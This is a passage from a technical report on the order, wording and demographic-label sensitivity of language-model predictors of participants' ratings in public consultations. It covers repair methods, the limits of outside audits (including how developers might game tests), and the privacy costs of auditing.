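| Correction for favoured positions | 12.5 | 67.9 |
| Training on reordered copies, 2 rounds | 9.8 | 68.6 |
| Training on reordered copies, 4 rounds | 9.5 | 67.7 |
| Processing each option separately | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 0.0 | 67.9 |

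The gap shrinks at almost the same rate as a standard error, though it isn't one. Dividing 10.4 by the square roots of 2, 4 and 8 gives 7.4, 5.2 and 3.7. Accuracy rose by less than a point.

The correction for favoured positions estimates the model's bias towards each position and adjusts every answer accordingly. It takes little computation, but it made the gap larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that order mostly affected different questions in different ways, which no single correction can fix. Subtracting the average advantage of the last rated example from every prediction in a consultation could fail for the same reason.

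Organisers can run the generative query on several orderings of the submissions and let the discriminative query choose among the resulting statements, since statements can't be averaged. Fish and colleagues already generate several candidates, so using a new order for each requires no extra queries. If a model draws on a given submission in only a third of the positions it could occupy, four random orders raise the chance that at least one candidate draws on it to 80%. Hierarchical summaries are another option for long lists.

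### A stable average can be wrong

Suppose a participant would rate a statement 3, but the model predicts 4.1, 4.7, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.4 under five orderings. The average is 4.4, and five more orderings would give nearly the same average. The averaged prediction passes a stability test but is still 1.4 points too high, and running more orderings would make the organisers more confident in it without correcting the error.

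If $B$ is the error of the average over all orderings, the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar{f}_m - u)^2\big] = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m}$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term. GPT-4o's mean absolute error in the abortion consultation was 0.93 points. If its errors were roughly normal and included the variance of 0.13 from the ordering example, removing all of that variance would lower the error only to about 0.88.

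*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured both effects on 41 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, combining the model's probabilities for each order with those for the reverse order raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. However, the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer under every order also rose, by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these new cases, the wrong answer was the one the model had already chosen most often.

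The same thing can happen when organisers average over the direction of the answer scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved the average answer of simulated survey respondents by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To correct for this, it reversed the scale for half of the responses. This balances the group average, but each answer still comes from only one direction. In a consultation, organisers should query every participant with the scale in both directions.

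In the earlier model of this bias, a share $\lambda$ of the probability goes to whichever level comes last. Averaging the two directions gives

$$\frac{f_{\text{up}} + f_{\text{down}}}{2} = (1-\lambda)\hat{u} + 3\lambda$$

The direction no longer matters, but the prediction has moved towards the middle of the scale. The vague writer from that example, with an unbiased rating of 4.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.3, gets 3.84 every time. If $\lambda$ were 1, everybody would get a 3.

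Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found something close to this extreme in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and averaged each model's answers over different option orders. After averaging, the models without instruction training gave every option nearly the same probability. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the real population's than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions. These models are old and had no information about a respondent, so a current predictor with a detailed submission should do better.

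Stability and accuracy can also conflict because of how the human ratings were collected. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), shuffling the answer options slightly reduced the match with human answers, which the paper attributes partly to people having seen the options in a fixed order. If accuracy also falls on ratings collected with the scale shown in both directions, the repair has probably removed useful information.

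### Separate queries for each participant

When one prompt asks for many participants' ratings, the predictions can depend on the order in which the participants are listed. Querying each participant separately, as Fish and colleagues' discriminative query already does, removes this effect, but every prompt then has to repeat the instructions and the statement.

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that score several documents in one prompt. A document's score depended on its position and on which other documents were in the prompt. Scoring each document separately avoids both effects, but it also prevents the model from comparing documents. Comparison helped when the task was to answer a question from several documents, but not when it was to judge a passage's relevance. Predicting one participant's approval is more like judging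 relevance, because the prediction should depend on that person's own submission.

Separate queries don't remove the effect of example order within a submission. Using one query per rated example would, but then no query would show that someone gives almost every statement a 6. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, processing each option separately lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. The model did especially badly on questions containing "not", because it processed the options without access to the question.

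Tree attention avoids most of this loss. It changes the model so that each option can draw on the question but not on the other options. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with it, order dependence disappeared and average accuracy didn't fall. Adding it to an already trained model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. A developer could try the same change with rated examples, but organisers who rent a hosted model can't change how it processes text.

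### Training on reordered and reworded copies

A developer can train a predictor on several versions of each submission, all paired with the participant's real rating. Training takes more compute, but each prediction still needs only one query.

Reordered copies alone have helped very little. Liu and colleagues reduced the gap by less than a point, and on unfamiliar datasets average accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.1% after four rounds. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among options in European languages, reports that they lowered the share of answers that changed with the order from 13.6% to 13.1%.

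Penalising disagreement directly works better. In *Zuse*, a penalty of this kind cut the share from 10.5% to 6.8% in a model with 4 billion parameters, at a cost of about 1.5 points of accuracy. Adapted to a preference predictor, the training objective used by Frohmann and colleagues would be

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(f(x_1) - u\big)^2 + \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\big)^2$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are versions of one submission, $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction for them, and $c$ sets how much disagreement matters. The first term keeps predictions close to the real rating $u$. Without it, Frohmann and colleagues report, a model becomes consistent but stops distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones. With both terms, a single order gave more stable selections than averaging ten orders of an untrained model.

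Training on paraphrased copies is riskier. If the paraphrases drop the word "probably" but keep the same rating, the model learns to ignore the word. It will then misread participants who are unsure, but still pass a stability test that uses similar paraphrases. The training data should therefore also include wording changes that ought to change the rating, and the auditor should use paraphrases from another source.

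A model trained on survey answers may still fail to distinguish between people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a model trained on the World Values Survey each gave everyone the same answer to one question on which real people varied. Both were right 79% of the time, more often than the models whose answers varied, so the problem couldn't have been detected from accuracy on that question alone.

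Developers can also edit a model's internal representations. Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' biases related to position, length and expressions of uncertainty by removing a direction associated with each bias from the representations, without significantly lowering overall accuracy. But a preference predictor needs to respond to expressions of uncertainty that reflect a participant's view. Repairs can also overcorrect. Some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

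### Rewriting submissions into a common format

Organisers can reduce the effect of writing style by having a model turn every submission into a record with the same fields, such as position, strength, exceptions and reasons. This takes one extra query per participant if they save and reuse the record. Fröhling and colleagues used a similar format for survey questions, with instructions to make each entry concise, self-contained and consistent with similar ones.

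Those instructions suit survey questions, but conciseness and consistency can erase what makes a submission unusual. Suppose one participant writes, "I absolutely want this to stay legal, because my religion sometimes requires it," and another writes, "I suppose it should stay legal. It's a private matter." Both records might read "Position: legal. Reason: personal freedom." The first participant's record then omits the intensity of their view and a reason few others gave. If these two people would rate a new statement 5 and 2, no predictor that uses only the records can distinguish them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 3.5, which is off by 1.5 for both.

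A rewriting model can also misunderstand a text if it doesn't see the context. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received only the incomplete opening of a survey question and wrote five versions that didn't fit the original answer options. A participant's answer such as "only in the first case" is as easy to misread, so the rewriting model needs the consultation's question too.

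The record should keep the participant's own words about how strongly they hold a preference and why, and participants should be able to correct it. Park and colleagues lost little overall accuracy when they replaced long interviews with summaries, but a limited search found no study of how often rewriting removes the strength of a preference or minority reasoning. Because saving the record hides any variation between rewrites, an auditor should start from the original text.

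### Removing demographic labels

Deleting demographic labels is easy and ensures that a label swap can't change the prediction. It may not reduce accuracy much. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks. Whether organisers should use a label that is informative is a separate question.

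But the text can still reveal the label. In the earlier example, an ambiguous sentence led to a prediction of 4.1 without a label, between the conservatives' average of 3.0 and the liberals' 4.6. Now suppose the participant also mentions going duck hunting, and the model becomes 90% confident that they are conservative. The prediction without a label becomes

$$0.9 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 4.6 = 3.16$$

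which is almost what the label would have produced.

An auditor can ask another model to guess the deleted demographic labels from the submissions. If it does much better than chance, the text still contains the information, though the predictor may not use it. The auditor can test that directly by changing "duck hunting" to "hiking" in a submission and comparing the predictions. Organisers could delete such details, but removing "when I was pregnant" might also remove the experience behind someone's opinion.

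### Recalibrating label effects to human ratings

Organisers who decide to use labels can shrink the model's shift to match real people's ratings. Let $f_0$ be the prediction without a label and $f_a$ the prediction with it. The corrected prediction is

$$f_{\text{corrected}} = f_0 + k\,(f_a - f_0), \qquad k = \frac{D_{\text{cond}}}{D_{\text{model}}}$$

In the earlier example, the conditional group difference was 0.04 and the model's shift was 0.15, so $k$ is about 0.27. The correction takes two queries per prediction, but the human ratings are the main cost. With 50 women and 50 men, the standard error of the conditional difference was also 0.04, so $k$ could be anywhere from below zero to about 0.8. That range is too wide to determine whether to ignore the label or keep most of its effect. A single $k$ also corrects only the average shift.

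Adjusting the mix of groups doesn't solve this problem. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that estimates stay biased if the answers within each group are wrong, even when the group sizes are exactly right.

The best evidence that human answers can correct simulated opinions concerns whole populations. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used 100 human answers to correct persona-based simulations. This reduced the average bias across three datasets from 50.76% to 5.35%. However, the corrected estimates were only about as precise as estimates from 107 human answers, so the simulation added about as much precision as seven more human answers would have. Another setting of the correction reduced the bias to 9.31% but made the estimates less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone.

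In a consultation, organisers have to estimate the correction on the example statements and assume that it carries over to the new ones. Before choosing the slate, they can check this assumption by asking some participants to rate a few of the new statements.

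## What does passing an outside audit show?

An organiser who has repaired a predictor may want an outside auditor to test it before the public has to rely on it. A pass shows that, in one version of the system, the tested predictions stayed within a set tolerance when the auditor changed particular submissions in particular ways. The strength of this evidence about the live consultation depends on what the auditor could see and how much the developer knew about the tests.

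### What existing audits have tested

A limited search found no published audit in which someone reordered, reworded or relabelled the submissions to a consultation and reran the deployed system. It also found no official guidance calling for such tests, though it did not cover EU law, international standards or data-protection rules. The evaluations it found cover systems that summarise responses, sort them into themes or speak for absent users, and most come from the teams that built the systems.

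The closest example is an academic audit, Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), which compared two official summaries of Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy with the submissions of 5,253 respondents. The summaries covered the submissions 9.1% and 8.0% less well than a random-participant baseline and effectively excluded 16.9% and 15.3% of participants. Exclusion rates ran from 33% to 88% among groups of submissions that were critical or sceptical of AI. Brevity and rhetorical style each helped predict how well a summary represented a participant. This is a good reason to run a paraphrase test, but it can't replace one, because people who write differently may also have different things to say.

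The UK Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built and evaluated a tool that finds themes in consultation responses and records which responses mention them. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool with human analysts using F₁, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the tool misses themes or adds wrong ones. The tool scored 0.75 when analysts worked without seeing its answers and 0.93 when they corrected its answers. The two tests used different consultations, so analysts' deference to the tool may explain only part of the gap. An auditor should still collect human judgments before showing anyone the model's output.

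Consult, a similar government tool, was also evaluated by its own developers. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and their decisions agreed more with the tool's than with each other's.

Existing guidance mostly concerns records. The Consultation Institute, a professional body, advises organisers to record the model version, configuration and prompts, and asks whether a model would give consistent outputs if rerun. It leaves open which audit standards would convince a court that officials had properly considered the consultation responses. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)* asks organisations whether they keep a record of their AI systems. Such records make a stability test easier, but an organisation can keep them without running one. Enríquez and colleagues call for independent evaluation of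 deliberation platforms, but the benchmarks they propose cover qualities such as perspective-taking and consensus formation.

### What an auditor needs to see

The auditor needs the model version and settings used in the consultation, the full prompts, and the code for every step before prompting, such as summarising. They must be able to rerun the system on altered versions of real submissions or realistic substitutes. They also need the raw predicted ratings, because a slate can stay the same while many predictions shift.

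*Black-box access* means an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs but can't look inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access is enough for many stability tests, since checking a metamorphic relation only requires comparing outputs.

However, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. Suppose the software sorts each participant's rated examples alphabetically before it builds the prompt. The system will then pass any test that reorders the raw submissions. But if the most strongly pro-choice example always ends up last, the model can still distort the gap between supporters and opponents by copying the last rating. The auditor can only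 find this by changing the final prompt.

An auditor without access to the model's probabilities also has to estimate each expected rating from repeated runs. In the earlier example, a single drawn rating had a variance of 0.49, so estimating one expected rating with a standard error of 0.1 would take 49 runs. But the probabilities are not a reliable guide to the model's uncertainty. The Department for Transport found that a model appeared almost certain of every yes-or-no decision about themes, even when human reviewers disagreed with it.

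| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions and published slate | Which views the slate leaves out | Whether another order or wording would have changed it |
| Black-box queries | Whether predictions change with order, wording or labels | Which step causes the change |
| Full pipeline and raw ratings | Which step causes the change and whether it affects the slate | Which predictions are right |
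| Participants | Whether paraphrases keep their meaning and predictions match their real ratings | Whether predictions are stable, unless the auditor can also rerun the system |

Another model can't replace the participants. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied their own platform, where AI agents give opinions and rank statements for absent users. Two model judges compared baseline statements with statements written under an instruction to be specific. One judge preferred the specific statements 26% of the time and the other 87%. Both figures count only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The filter is sensible, but a stability audit should also report how many comparisons it removes.

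Organisers can't treat silence as approval either. Only 8 of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents revised one. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions are right has to ask participants directly.

### Why a pass can mislead

The test cases may be easier than the real consultation. The Department for Transport cites Francis and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, which performed much better on model-written data. The department's own check for demographic bias used responses from people recruited online, but only 11 were aged 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse either group. A predictor that passes an audit on fluent paragraphs may also fail on one-line comments.

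Developers who know the tests can also prepare for them. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer can change a model's outputs on test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, the software could store each participant's first predicted rating and return it for any similar submission. The predictions would look almost perfectly stable, even though the stored rating would be as arbitrary as before.

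Anyone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the results can guarantee a pass. Even an honest pass may no longer hold if the organisers later replace the model. The Department for Transport upgraded its models and methods during its live trials. The tool's F₁ for finding the main themes was 0.86 and 0.87 on two datasets, and 0.95 and 0.98 on the two for which it had the upgrades. The overall score of 0.90 combines these different versions of the tool. The department thinks the upgrades probably explain the higher scores, but another upgrade could make predictions less stable.

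### Secret cases, fixed plans and retesting

The auditor should keep some test cases secret, ideally by drawing them from live submissions after the developer has finished changing the system, and compare the results with those from published cases of the same kind. If 2% of the published cases exceed the tolerance and 15% of the secret ones do, the developer has probably tuned the system to the published tests. The auditor needs new secret cases for the next audit, because the developer may have seen the old ones.

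A clean result on a small set of cases still leaves room for failures. If none of $n$ independent cases fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate $p$ is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that passes an audit of 100 cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. With 300 cases, the limit falls to 1%. Both limits apply only to submissions and changes like those tested.

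Before running any tests, the auditor should publish a dated plan with the changes to be tested, the number of versions, the tolerance, the groups to compare and the rules for rejecting a paraphrase. It should also commit the auditor to publishing the result, whatever it is. Suppose a predictor's average shift is exactly at the tolerance, so that an equivalence test has a 5% chance of passing it. An organiser who commissions five independent audits of that predictor and publishes only the best has a 23% chance of obtaining a pass.

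The organisers should keep the model version, settings, prompts and code fixed until the slate is final. They may be unable to prevent every change to a hosted model, but they can save 50 inputs, rerun them at the start and end of the consultation, and check whether the predictions differ by more than run-to-run variation. If they differ by more than that, the earlier audit pass no longer applies.

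The auditor needs to run all the tests again whenever the model, prompt or summariser changes. If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the audit, so the auditor should save the original outputs and probabilities.

### The privacy cost

A thorough audit exposes participants' political views to more people and companies. The first seven tests in the sample battery take up to 8,500 queries, and each sends someone's submission to whoever hosts the model. Writing the paraphrases may involve a second company. European data-protection law gives political opinions special protection, and a submission about abortion can also reveal the writer's religion or health.

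*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) argues that consent and privacy boundaries must be explicit when consultation data pass between organisations. People who agreed to take part in a consultation have not necessarily agreed to let an auditor rewrite their words. The stance-reversal test creates a text in which a real person seems to argue against their own position, and leaking that text could do more harm than leaking the original.

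Removing names doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 participants are spread at random over 50 combinations of gender, age band and ethnic group. The expected number who are alone in their combination is

$$100 \times \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{99} \approx 14$$

In real data, members of small groups are more likely to be alone. The auditor can merge small groups before publishing results, but the public then learns less about how the predictor treats each one.

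Organisers can ask participants for separate consent to the audit during the survey and let the auditor work inside the organisers' secure systems. The auditor can delete the altered texts after the review and keep only the scores, though this makes the audit harder to repeat. Using invented submissions avoids most of the privacy risk, but passing an audit based on them is weaker evidence about real participants.

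### What the report should contain

The auditor should state what access they had. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know this to interpret the result. The following example report uses invented results for a consultation with 100 participants and five statements. Shifts are in points on the 0 to 6 scale, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
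| System and access | One fixed version; full pipeline and raw ratings; no contact with participants |
| Relations tested | Five orders of the rated examples, three paraphrases of the free text, one gender swap |
| How the auditor checked equivalence | Two reviewers approved 270 of 300 paraphrases |
| Run-to-run variation | Standard deviation of 0.2 |
| Average shift, with a tolerance of 0.1 set in advance | Reordering: 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07), pass. Paraphrasing: −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04), no pass |
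| Individual predictions | 33% of pairs with different orders differed by more than 0.5, compared with 8% for identical inputs |
| Paraphrase shift by group | Native speakers: −0.01. The 20 others: −0.15 (−0.33 to 0.03) |
| Gender swap | "Woman" instead of "man": +0.05; too few real ratings to say whether this is justified |
| Slate | One of five statements survived 52% of reordered reruns, compared with 94% of identical ones |
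| Accuracy on real ratings | Mean absolute error of 0.9; 82% of within-statement pairs in the right order |

An organiser with these results could report that "in the version tested, reordering people's rated examples changed the average prediction by less than 0.1 points, but it often moved individual predictions by more than half a point, and one statement's place on the slate depended on the order. The audit did not establish that paraphrasing changes the average this little." The results don't support the broader claim that "an independent audit confirmed that the predictions are stable and fair".

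Official announcements about consultation tools have been less careful. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* describes Consult's results as "nearly identical" after expert review. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F₁ of 0.76, with reviewers leaving the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. "Nearly identical" refers to the ranking of themes, which can stay almost the same even when many responses change theme.

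The choice of comparison can also make a tool look better than it is. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But it is easier to agree with either of two groups than with one. If every decision were a choice between yes and no, the tool would automatically match one group in the 45% of cases where the groups disagreed. It could then reach 83% by matching the experts in only 69% of the cases where they agreed. Consult can assign several themes to a response, so these figures may not apply exactly, but the comparison still favours the tool.

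People can misreport even carefully worded findings. The Department for Transport found no evidence of systematic demographic bias on the three questions it analysed, but added that it could not rule bias out. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported the opposite of the department's finding, that the tool was systematically less accurate for specific groups, under a headline that overstated the department's claim. An auditor can make both errors less likely by replacing "no evidence of bias" with the largest difference between groups that is consistent with the data, and by naming the groups that were too small to test.
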